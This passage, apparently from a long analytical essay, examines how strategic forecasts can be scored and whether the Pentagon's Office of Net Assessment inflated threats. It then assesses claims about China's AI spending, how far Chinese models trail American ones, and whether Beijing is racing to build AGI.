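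Doctors also cannot tell from one recovery whether a drug worked, because the patient might have recovered without it. Researchers therefore give the drug to one group of patients and withhold it from a similar group. Strategists could not run such a trial on the Soviet Union because there was only one. Doctors can learn from their mistakes by seeing many patients with the same disease, while a strategist may study a single rival for an entire career.

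These disadvantages should make strategists less confident than doctors, but they don't exempt strategists' work from being checked. Researchers can check parts of a strategic diagnosis without waiting for a war. After 1991, for example, they could compare what Soviet émigrés had told Marshall's interviewers about the Red Army with Soviet records or veterans' accounts.

### Making a judgment that can be scored

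An analyst can make a broad diagnosis easier to test by naming dated indicators, which are specific events that should happen by a certain time if she is right. An analyst who thinks a rival is preparing to attack submarines, for example, might expect it to test a particular sensor within three years. If the test doesn't happen, she should become less confident. But she may choose events that would happen anyway, such as the rival launching another ship. A useful indicator has to be much more likely if her diagnosis is correct than if it isn't.

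When analysts give probabilities, others can score them afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose someone had asked three analysts in 1975 whether the Soviet navy would be able to find most American missile submarines in the open ocean by the end of 1985.

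| Forecast | Score if it could not | Score if it could |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the public evidence, the Soviet navy could not, so the analyst who said 5 per cent did best. But one forecast is weak evidence of her skill, since she may have been lucky. Judging skill requires average scores over many forecasts, and an office that looks 20 years ahead will wait a long time for those. The Brier score is also a poor way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. If a war doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 per cent scores almost the same as one of 5 per cent, though a government might prepare very differently for each.

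Officials with clearances can score forecasts that are still secret. The CIA later published evaluations of its own strategic forecasts from 1976 and 1989, but outsiders need the originals to check such work. In *Listing Declassified National Estimates* (1996), the CIA said it had not tried to withhold embarrassing material and wanted scholars to be able to judge its analysts' performance. Most of the released pages still had deletions. If an agency refuses a request, researchers can appeal to a government panel, whose decisions appear in the National Archives' *ISCAP Releases*. Some secrets about submarines and intelligence sources may be worth keeping, but not every forecast about the Soviet Union needs to stay secret now that the country no longer exists.

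Desch called for systematic scrutiny of ONA's work and was prepared to see the office close if the work failed. Reviewers who disagree with an assessment have good reason to look for its mistakes, but Team B was a review by opponents, and it replaced some of the agencies' errors with its own. A better review would include both critics who think the assessment overstates the threat and critics who think it understates it, and would require each to submit forecasts that could also be scored.

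Team B's warning about the early 1980s shows how much an author would have to add. The team wrote of "the possibility of a relatively short term threat cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted this passage and praised the team for exposing flaws in the CIA's methods, but it did not ask whether the threat had ever crested. With invented probabilities, a version that could be scored would be:

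> There is a 20 per cent chance that Soviet forces will attack the territory of a NATO member between the start of 1980 and the end of 1983, and a 10 per cent chance that they will do so in the following four years.

The second forecast is necessary because a threat that peaks must also decline. Neither attack happened, so the scores are 0.04 and 0.01. An analyst who had said 2 per cent for each period would have scored 0.0004 both times. Saying that American rearmament had deterred Moscow would not excuse the higher scores, because an unconditional forecast should already allow for the likely American response.

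Team B might have objected that "threat" meant political intimidation, not an attack. It would then have needed to say which concessions it expected Moscow to win, from whom and by when.

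## Did net assessment serve the case for larger budgets?

If nobody scores an analyst's forecasts, she loses little by being wrong, and she may even gain if her mistakes suit the people who pay her. Some critics think this explains Marshall's long career. In *The Man From ONA*, a 1999 investigation for The Nation, Ken Silverstein quoted an unnamed former Pentagon official who said Marshall was one of those who could always come up with "the stuff that backs the needs of industry".

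This accusation can mean three things. Officials or defence companies may have paid for the conclusions they wanted. Marshall and his contractors may have sincerely believed in the threats that justified larger budgets. Or the funding arrangement may only have given them an opportunity to please their patrons, whether or not they took it. To prove that someone bought a conclusion, a critic would need something like a letter asking for a particular answer, or an analyst who changed his mind when the money arrived. If an analyst held the same view before anyone paid him, he probably believed it.

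### How honest analysis can become advocacy

Suppose five experts estimate how many missiles a rival will have in ten years, and their answers are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140, for an average of 100. An office that studies long-term competition hires only the experts who think the rival wants superiority, who happen to be the three with the highest estimates. The office's average is 120, though nobody lied or changed an estimate.

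Funding can have a similar effect over time. An expert who reports that a threat has disappeared also removes the reason for her next contract. She may report it anyway and move to another subject, while colleagues who still see danger get their contracts renewed. After twenty years, most of the remaining specialists will be people who see danger.

Secrecy makes the resulting errors harder to correct, because the outsiders most likely to object can't read the work. The armed services also affect which studies get attention. An air force that wants a new bomber has to argue that a rival's air defences could stop the old one, so its generals will quote a study that describes such defences and ignore one that doesn't, whatever either author intended.

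ONA chose its own contractors, depended on a continuing rivalry for its purpose and kept most of its work secret. This exposed it to all these pressures but does not show that they changed its conclusions.

### ONA and its contractors

*Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, puts ONA's cost at about $10 million to $20 million a year. Desch wrote in The National Interest, without giving a source, that CSBA, Krepinevich's think tank, reportedly received almost $3 million a year from ONA, or 40 per cent of its budget. If the figures are right, losing ONA's funding would have badly damaged CSBA.

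That gave CSBA a strong reason to keep Marshall happy. But Krepinevich had served on Marshall's staff before he ran the think tank, so he probably shared Marshall's outlook before CSBA took any of ONA's money. The payments are better evidence that Marshall funded people who already agreed with him than that he changed their minds.

The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG, 2022) reported that would-be contractors wrote their own proposals to ONA on a dozen broad topics, including naval warfare, economics and a catch-all for anything else that might interest the Pentagon. Two ONA analysts graded each proposal separately, a third also graded those above $1 million, and the research director decided which to fund. ONA therefore didn't usually set the exact question or the answer, but it could favour researchers whose questions it liked.

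The inspectors reviewed 127 proposals, 32 of which ONA had funded, and found two awards that were hard to explain. Both analysts had rated a proposal called "Anticipating a Major Shift in U.S. Military Strategy" as marginal, which should have ruled it out, but ONA paid $360,603 for it. ONA also paid the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, $648,728 for a study called "Civilization and Barbarism in Future World Politics". One analyst read the proposal five times without finding its purpose, and wrote that he would "hide it from the majority of the Department".

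ONA's director, James Baker, didn't know why the office had funded either proposal. He said he could overrule the analysts when he knew more about a subject than they did, though the written rules contained no such exception. This is evidence of wide discretion but not of a preference for alarming conclusions, since neither the titles nor the analysts' comments show what the studies would say about a threat.

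### When ONA's work reached Congress

Silverstein's best example is from the 1970s. He says that in one of his earliest studies, Marshall accused the CIA of seriously underestimating Soviet military spending and power, and that James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, promptly used the study to press Congress for more money. But Silverstein doesn't say which study, or how much money Congress added because of it. If the study concerned the Soviet defense burden, Marshall's finding was sound, but Schlesinger would have been misusing it if he presented it as proof of more Soviet weapons.

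In the 1990s ONA paid RAND for a study that put China's military spending at about $140 billion a year. Silverstein reports that this was more than twice other high estimates and seven or eight times the usual low ones. Adjusting for lower Chinese prices could explain part of the gap, as it does in more recent disputes. Silverstein doesn't describe RAND's method and gives no sign that anyone at ONA asked for a high number.

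He also mentions that Marshall gave secret testimony in 1998 to Donald Rumsfeld's commission on missile threats. The commission warned that countries such as North Korea could soon threaten the United States with ballistic missiles, and in 1999 President Clinton signed a law requiring a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Nobody outside the commission knows how much Marshall's testimony mattered. Six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and the launch probably did more to persuade Congress than any witness did.

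Silverstein is sometimes unreliable about Marshall. He claims that Marshall and several RAND colleagues devised the missile gap while advising Kennedy in 1960, but the intelligence agencies had begun issuing their alarming forecasts in 1957.

His evidence that the defence industry valued Marshall is stronger. In 1997 William Cohen, the new secretary of defense, proposed to lower ONA's status. James Roche, a former aide of Marshall's who had moved to the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman, led defence executives and hawkish members of Congress against the plan, and Cohen soon gave way. Northrop wanted to sell more of its B-2 stealth bombers, so it had an interest in an office that worried about well-defended rivals. Roche also had a personal reason to help his old boss. But the companies were defending an office whose views they already liked, which is different from having paid for those views.

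### Senator Grassley's inquiries

In 2019 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, began investigating whether ONA had used its research contracts with Stefan Halper for partisan purposes. Halper was a Cambridge professor whom American newspapers had named as an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. ONA had given him four contracts between 2012 and 2016, worth $1.05 million in total, mostly for studies of China and its relations with Russia and India.

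The DoD inspector general's *Research Project on DoD Office of Net Assessment Contract Management* (2019) reported no finding of partisan use. Halper had delivered the studies, nearly all on time, but ONA couldn't show that he had done the interviews he promised. Only 12 of the 2,255 footnotes in the four sets of studies cited an interview by Halper. His list of contributors and advisers for the last contract included Marshall, who had approved the first three contracts, but ONA had no evidence that Marshall or the other prominent people listed had contributed.

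ONA's staff told the inspectors that this was not unique to Halper. They judged a study by its content and didn't check whether the contractor had followed his plan. That is a poor way to supervise research on a rival's intentions, because readers need to know whether an interview took place to judge how much to trust the account of it. Grassley (2019) told the acting secretary of defense that ONA's controls over the work it paid for were "weak or non-existent".

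DoD OIG's *Audit of the Office of Net Assessment's Contract Administration Procedures* (2022) followed with a fuller review. Between October 2015 and December 2020, the Pentagon awarded 92 contracts for ONA, worth $35.4 million. The auditors examined 23 of them and found faults in every one. They concluded that officials had wrongly approved $9.8 million in invoices.

Of the $9.8 million, $9.1 million consisted of invoices approved by trained ONA staff who had no letter formally authorising them to do so. The contracting office that served ONA should have issued those letters but had not. The auditors did not say that the $9.8 million was lost. They were more worried about two service contracts worth $4.1 million, for which ONA could not verify that it had received everything it paid for. They did not examine whether any study's conclusions were sound, and they left out ONA's work with federally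 funded research centres.

Grassley went further in a February 2022 Senate speech, recorded under the title *Office of Net Assessment*, calling ONA a "slush fund" for "irrelevant and political research projects". He had some reason to be suspicious. In December 2020, he complained that ONA had still not produced all the documents he wanted (Grassley 2020). Grassley (2025) recounts that when he asked for a list of five years' contracts, ONA classified the entire list and then refused to declassify it.

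The studies that Grassley cites as waste are poor evidence of threat inflation. One, from 2009, traced American belligerence to Scotch-Irish culture, slaveholding and Protestant beliefs. Another tried to diagnose Vladimir Putin from the way he moved. The first doesn't make a foreign threat look larger, and neither does much to support buying more ships. In the same speech, Grassley complained that China had developed hypersonic missiles while ONA was wasting money. He wanted the office to pay more attention to foreign weapons, while Desch thought it had been too alarmed by them.

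### The "Office of No Threat Assessments"

Others had complained earlier that ONA was neglecting threats. The Washington Times (2016) reported that the office, by then under Baker, was spending most of its $20 million on outside research and producing few formal net assessments. Some military officers had begun calling it the "Office of No Threat Assessments". The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officer, was writing its own assessments of Russia and China, with stark warnings of growing danger. Andrew May, ONA's associate director, reportedly worried that military assessments would be more hawkish than civilian ones.

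The newspaper relied heavily on unnamed officials and was openly hostile to the Obama administration, but it had no obvious reason to invent a reputation for complacency. It also criticised ONA for funding Jesse Ausubel, a scholar who expected rising prosperity to reduce conflict. An office that existed to supply threats would probably not have funded that view. However, the complaint provides little evidence about Marshall's own years.

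The officers' nickname does show that some of ONA's readers thought the office was failing at its job when it didn't produce alarming assessments, even though it was also supposed to look for rivals' weaknesses.

Whether ONA had stopped writing net assessments depends partly on what counts as one. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Baker testified ONA had not done one since 2007, and it cited Krepinevich and Watts's book for the view that the last formal one dated from the 1980s. But in March 2022 DoD OIG found that four of the 29 recent ONA products it reviewed were labeled net assessments, and that the office had reported issuing two "net assessment products" in 2020. Baker may have been right at the time, since by Grassley's account he testified in 2018. Full assessments took six to eight years, and the office also counted preliminary ones.

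### From Team B to the build-up

Team B is the most familiar example of analysis said to have produced a larger budget. Its members thought Moscow wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Someone leaked the team's conclusions, a pressure group called the Committee on the Present Danger spread them, and Congress paid for the build-up that followed. It is harder to show that each of these events caused the next.

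The New York Times reported the leaked dispute on its front page on 26 December 1976, and the following July Richard Pipes, the team's leader, explained his view of Soviet nuclear strategy in the magazine *Commentary*. Readers could therefore learn the team's main argument without seeing the secret evidence for it, and CIA analysts who disagreed could not publish their evidence in reply.

The Committee on the Present Danger was a private group of former officials, scholars, business leaders and union leaders who thought the United States was falling behind. Pipes was a founding member, and so was Paul Nitze, one of Team B's advisers. The founders had been planning the committee since March 1976, before Team B started work, and they announced it on 11 November, six weeks before the newspaper story. Team B gave the committee arguments to use, but it can't have been the reason for creating it.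 Marshall, a serving official, was not one of the founders, though Desch treats Marshall's quarrel with the CIA as part of the same conservative discontent.

Jimmy Carter was not persuaded at first. After becoming president in January 1977, he trimmed the defence budget he had inherited, and in June he cancelled the B-1 bomber. He agreed with NATO allies that year to aim for 3 per cent annual growth in defence spending after inflation, but mainly in response to Soviet forces in Europe.

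The committee had more influence in the Senate. It opposed Paul Warnke, whom Carter had nominated to negotiate on nuclear arms, and the Senate confirmed him by 58 votes to 40, well short of the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs. Nitze then became a leading critic of the SALT II treaty, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Several senators demanded more defence spending in return for their support, and on 12 December Carter promised to increase it by nearly 5 per cent a year.

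Carter's promise is the best evidence that the committee affected the budget, because he made it about two weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. But he was also under pressure from the hostage crisis in Iran, which had begun in November, and from new Soviet missiles aimed at Europe. The senators who wanted more spending had their own reasons, including years of falling budgets after the Vietnam War.

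The invasion then changed public opinion quickly. In the General Social Survey, a regular poll of American adults, the share who said the country was spending too little on defence rose from about a quarter in 1978 to more than half in early 1980. By 1982, with Reagan's build-up under way, it had fallen back to about three in ten. If Team B and the committee had been the main cause, opinion should have moved more in 1977 and 1978, when their arguments were new. Their arguments could still have influenced how Americans understood the invasion. A voter who had already heard that Moscow was seeking superiority was more likely to see the invasion as part of a plan than as an attempt to rescue a failing client government.

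Reagan had joined the committee in 1979, and as president he appointed dozens of its members, including Pipes and Nitze. American defence spending rose from about 4.5 per cent of output in 1979 to about 6 per cent in 1985. The committee's members helped carry out the build-up, but Reagan had favoured a stronger military for years before he joined. Most of the money went on things that Team B had not studied. Strategic nuclear forces received about a tenth of the Pentagon's budget, and much of the rest paid for ships, aircraft, training and troops' wages.

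ONA had only a small part in these events. Marshall briefed Team B, but no public document shows that he leaked its report, worked with the committee or caused any particular increase in spending.

### The defenders' replies

Krepinevich writes in his CNAS essay that ONA's funding was "budget dust" in Pentagon slang. He is right about the scale. At $20 million a year, ONA would have cost about one dollar in every 40,000 of the Pentagon's $850 billion budget. Its small budget is a good answer to Grassley's complaint about waste but a weak one to the charge of advocacy, because a cheap study can help justify an expensive weapon. Krepinevich himself credits the office with reshaping American strategy, so he can't also argue that it was too small to matter.

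Defenders also say that Marshall annoyed the armed services by criticising weapons they prized. Krepinevich recalls his motto as "We're here to inform, not to please," and Marshall did sometimes live up to it. In 2001 Rumsfeld asked him to lead a strategy review, and newspapers reported that he doubted the value of large aircraft carriers and short-range fighters. Officers and members of Congress objected. The Navy kept its carriers, and that October the Pentagon chose a company to build a new short-range fighter, which became the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programme.

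An office that only wanted to please the services wouldn't have questioned carriers, as Marshall's did. But his doubts about carriers helped the case for other weapons. The AirSea Battle plan, which ONA championed, relied on stealthy bombers and submarines for its first strikes, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Northrop could welcome that plan even if the Navy's carrier captains hated it. Marshall's criticism of some weapons is therefore good evidence that he didn't serve the military as a whole, but it isn't evidence that his advice would have lowered spending.

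The third reply is that a strategy of imposing costs on a rival can change what the United States buys without raising total spending. This is true in principle, since the Pentagon could have paid for low-flying bombers by buying fewer tanks.

When Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, he relied instead on cruise missiles, which, like the B-1, fly low and would have forced the Soviet Union to improve its air defences. In 1981 Reagan kept the cruise missiles and also ordered 100 B-1s, for about $20 billion. Someone who believed in imposing costs on the Soviet Union could have defended either decision, so the strategy did not require a larger budget, but it gave officials who already wanted more money another reason to ask for it.

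### Bought, sincere or merely possible?

Nobody has produced evidence that a company or an official paid ONA for a conclusion. ONA funded some research that undercut the case for alarm, including the interviews with former Soviet officials. The classified list of contracts might contain worse examples, but critics who treat its secrecy as a sign of guilt repeat Team B's mistake, which was to treat the lack of evidence for a non-acoustic submarine detection system as a sign that the Soviets might have deployed one.

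The evidence for shared beliefs is much stronger. Krepinevich worked for Marshall before he received Marshall's funding, and the Committee on the Present Danger began to form before Team B met. These people mostly sought each other out because they already agreed, and some then gained money or office from it. Shared beliefs can mislead a government as badly as corruption can, because a secretary of defense who consults five such experts may think he has heard five independent opinions.

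ONA also had the opportunity to favor contractors who reported a stronger threat. Its staff didn't check contractors' interviews, its director could fund proposals that his analysts had rejected, and few outsiders could read the results. To find out whether ONA did this, a researcher would need to check whether contractors whose studies reported a weaker threat were less likely to get another contract.

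## Have claims about China's AI been overstated?

Thomas Mahnken, who succeeded Krepinevich as head of CSBA, treats artificial intelligence as another long-term competition. In his *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), he said the contest with China over AI would shape world politics for decades, though he called its scope uncertain.

Others are more alarmed and accept the AI race narrative, in which either the United States or China must win a race to decisive AI. They usually make three specific claims about China: it spends more on AI than the United States, its best models are close to the American ones or ahead of them, and its government is trying to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a country could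 spend a great deal on AI without wanting AGI, or come close to the leaders on a much smaller budget.

### Does China spend more?

In 2023 Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, an American company that prepares data for training AI models and sells its services to the Pentagon. That July he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year. Later in the same statement he dropped the word "government" and said that "the U.S." was spending three times less than China (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). This turned a claim about public budgets into a claim about whole countries. TIME then reported that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI tools.

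Wang's figure for China seems to come from a forecast by the market research firm IDC. CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023) put IDC's number at $14.75 billion for the country's entire AI industry. A third of that is $4.9 billion, which is believable as AI spending by the American government but far too low for the whole American economy. Wang was apparently comparing spending by everyone in China, including companies, with spending by the American government alone.

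A like-for-like comparison reverses the claim. CGTN's article put China's share at about 10 per cent of the world total, and IDC expected the United States to account for more than half, so America was spending at least five times as much as China. Wang's first statement may have been literally true, but evidence available at the time contradicted the national comparison, since China's share appeared in the same sentence as the figure he used.

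In 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, an Air Force general, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI in 2017 and would be spending at least $70 billion by 2020. In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested such figures against Chinese public sources. They concluded that the government had invested a few billion dollars in AI research and development in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in that estimate, but were more confident that the government wasn't spending tens of billions a year.

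CSET (2019) claimed only that China had "probably not been dramatically outspending the US government". It did not show that Beijing was spending less than Washington. The American government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*, so Chinese spending of "a few billion" could still have been higher. Jamieson's figures apparently covered private spending too, so the study doesn't refute them directly. But IDC's later figure for the whole Chinese industry in 2023 was about a fifth of what she had predicted for 2020.

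| Estimate | What it covers | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold | Chinese government AI research | 2018 | a few billion dollars |
| Jamieson's forecast | Apparently all Chinese AI spending | 2020 | at least $70 billion |
| IDC, reported by CGTN | The whole Chinese AI industry | 2023 | $14.75 billion |

IDC did not expect China to catch up quickly, either. It predicted in *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) that China would account for 8.9 per cent of world AI spending in 2026. The forecast came a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a surge of investment, so its dollar amounts are now badly out of date.

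The claim has better support for military spending. At the 2023 hearing Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he understood that China was spending almost ten times as much as the United States on AI as a percentage of its military budget. Comparing percentages can mislead when the budgets differ in size. If China's military budget is a third of America's, ten times the percentage is only a little more than three times as much money.

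CSET's researchers examined more than 18,300 public Chinese contracts to estimate what the military was buying. According to the South China Morning Post, they found that China's military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more. Secrecy makes any exact comparison doubtful, and the finding is far from Khanna's tenfold difference. Still, it gives people who worry about Chinese military AI a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on Wang's numbers.

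Recent figures show far more investment in AI in the United States than in China. Stanford University's AI Index counted about $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion in Chinese AI. That comparison leaves out Chinese state money, such as the fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) that the government set up in 2024 to invest in the chip industry. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, later promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. American companies, however, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

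Computing power may be a better measure than money, because companies need huge numbers of specialised chips to train advanced models and run them for customers. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted sales of the best chips to China. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its restrictions.

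Anthropic supports the restrictions and argues that they work, so it has some reason to stress the size of the gap. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also exaggerates the American advantage, since Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips too. Smugglers bring some into China, Chinese companies rent others in foreign data centres, and the Trump administration has conditionally allowed sales of one advanced model, the H200. But people who reject the race narrative, such as Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, also say that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones.

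### How far behind are Chinese models?

Wang also told Congress that China had launched more than 79 large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, since 2020. The number of models is a poor guide to their quality, just as the number of Soviet divisions was a poor guide to their fighting strength. Better measures were scarce at the time, and prominent Americans confidently overestimated or underestimated China's AI.

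In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that, in his opinion, the contest was already over. Chaillan had seen from the inside how slowly the Pentagon bought software, so his complaints about American bureaucracy deserved attention, but they were weak evidence of what Chinese labs could do. An official commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had warned in March that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. Chaillan's claim went much further, and he had no public evidence to justify it.

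Schmidt later made the opposite error. In May 2024 he said the United States was two or three years ahead of China, which he considered an eternity in AI. Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute had been more cautious at the 2023 hearing. He said he had doubted until recently that the United States would hold the advantage, but that language models and limits on China's access to chips might now allow the United States to surge ahead.

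On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a model of the same kind that had been released in preview four months earlier, on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1 surprised many people who had thought China was years behind, but earlier Chinese models should have made it less surprising. By the middle of 2024, Chinese companies had released models that came close to the original GPT-4 on some tests, little more than a year after OpenAI released it. Schmidt said in November 2024 that China had been catching up remarkably fast.

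After R1's release came a new exaggeration, as many commentators said that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI for less than $6 million. DeepSeek had already reported in a public paper that the final training run of an earlier model, V3, cost $5.6 million, and had said that this excluded its research and previous experiments. The true cost of building R1, including the chips and staff, was much higher.

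Researchers now usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a delay. Suppose the best American model scores 60 on a test in January, and the best Chinese model reaches 60 in May. The Chinese model is four months behind, even if the best American score has risen to 75 by then. The delay doesn't show how much a buyer or an army would lose by using the weaker model. A four-month delay matters more when models are improving quickly.

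In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, put the best open models about four months behind the frontier. Anyone can download and run an open model, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months", though it called this necessarily uncertain. These estimates agree fairly well, given that they cover different models and skills, but they may already be out of date because they predate the American models released in September 2026.

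Neither Epoch nor the British institute measured the whole gap between the two countries. American companies sometimes keep their strongest models from the public, which makes the United States look weaker than it is. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models closed, according to Anthropic, so a comparison of open models may understate China's position. The two measurements also don't cover how many chips each country has to run its models, how widely its companies use them, or what its armed forces can do with them.

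Some Chinese progress may depend on distillation, which here means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger American one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and says it helps explain how they stay close with fewer chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replies in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic is a poor judge of such behaviour because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's accusation is false. If Anthropic is right, distillation helps Chinese labs follow closely, but it would not be enough to put them ahead.

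The claim that Chinese models are close to the frontier was therefore reasonable by the second half of 2024 and has been well supported since R1's release. There has never been comparable evidence that they are ahead. Anthropic, which has as much reason as anyone to warn about Chinese competition, says that American labs have the most advanced models.

### Is Beijing trying to build AGI first?

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing the *New Yorker*, recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch".

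No public evidence of such a project has appeared in the nine years since. If Altman said what the officials remember, and was relying only on rumour, he inflated the threat. This charge is weaker than the one against Wang's figure because it rests on later recollections, while Wang spoke in a public hearing. Altman might also have heard something in private that has never been made public.

In July 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. American officials were right to take this seriously. A witness later told Congress's China commission, in testimony published by the think tank CSIS, that China's leaders saw AI as foundational to economic and military power. But a government can want to lead in AI as it wants to lead in shipbuilding, by having the best companies and the most customers. The plan is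 good evidence that China wanted to lead the industry, but that ambition is only weak evidence of a crash programme to build a single, decisive AI system.

Later plans are mostly about using AI. In its 2025 AI+ Initiative, the State Council told ministries and industries to adopt AI in manufacturing, science, healthcare and public services. Transformer points out that the initiative mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies over decades.

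The plans are weak evidence about any secret programme, since a government that wanted to hide one would leave it out of them. The lack of any mention should still lower the probability a little, as with the Soviet submarine detectors. China's use of its chips is a better test. In the American view, building AGI requires enormous computing power in one place, and the Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to gather the country's chips for such a project.

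Even this test has a weakness, because some Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI by another route. Zhu Songchun, who directs the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The Chinese state therefore does support AGI research, and American analysts should be careful about looking only for a Chinese copy of OpenAI.

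In November 2024 the leading recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation included a definition of AGI and a request for long-term contracts and priority supplies for American AI companies, but it did not identify any Chinese programme that the American one would be racing against. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that countries which exploit new technology first can shift the balance of power. His second point is reasonable as history, but it doesn't show what China was doing in 2024.

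The commission could have cited some evidence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had called for attention to the development of general AI, and the following month the city of Beijing had announced measures to support it. These statements justified watching China closely but not certainty about a race, especially since the Politburo had also asked officials to guard against the risks in the same sentence that mentioned general AI.

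The strongest criticism of the claim is in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), where Cambridge University researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this conclusion and broadly agree with it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They find that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They also see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race.

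Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding about who tells the story does not show whether it is true, even if some of those people stand to gain from it. Americans could be the first to notice a Chinese programme, or the only people free to discuss it. His argument depends more on the lack of Chinese actions that fit the story. He also does not dismiss the danger of a decisive lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as saying it is plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep and extend its advantage indefinitely. He could therefore believe that winning a race would matter enormously and still deny that China has entered one.

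Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States has not consistently raced either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. The United States also has no state AGI project like the one the commission proposed. Private companies do most of the work, and the government helps them with permits, contracts and restrictions on foreign rivals. If that counts as racing for AGI, the lack of a Chinese Manhattan Project doesn't prove that China isn't racing.

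### The case that China is racing

Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another leading developer, have all said they aim to build AGI, and that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But it argues that these companies invest far less than Western labs, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. The comparison is unfair because Zhipu is much smaller than Alibaba, but even Alibaba's three-year investment plan is small by American standards, so the argument is still sound.

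The state supports these companies and takes an interest in them. Besides the chip fund, Beijing set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in January 2025. The following month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. A government might do this for any valuable industry, and would certainly do so for one it thought could decide the balance of power.

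China's military, the PLA, is interested too. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" warfare as a way to catch up with, and eventually surpass, the American armed forces. Anthropic says that the PLA has already bought systems based on DeepSeek's models to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks. This is good evidence that the PLA wants useful AI, which American forces also buy, but steering drones doesn't require AGI.

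Anthropic's best argument applies whether or not Beijing has a plan for AGI. The Chinese government has great power over companies in its territory, so if one of them built a decisive system first, the government could probably take control of it. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American one, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to break into American infrastructure. On this view, American officials should care how close Chinese companies are, whatever is in the latest five-year plan.

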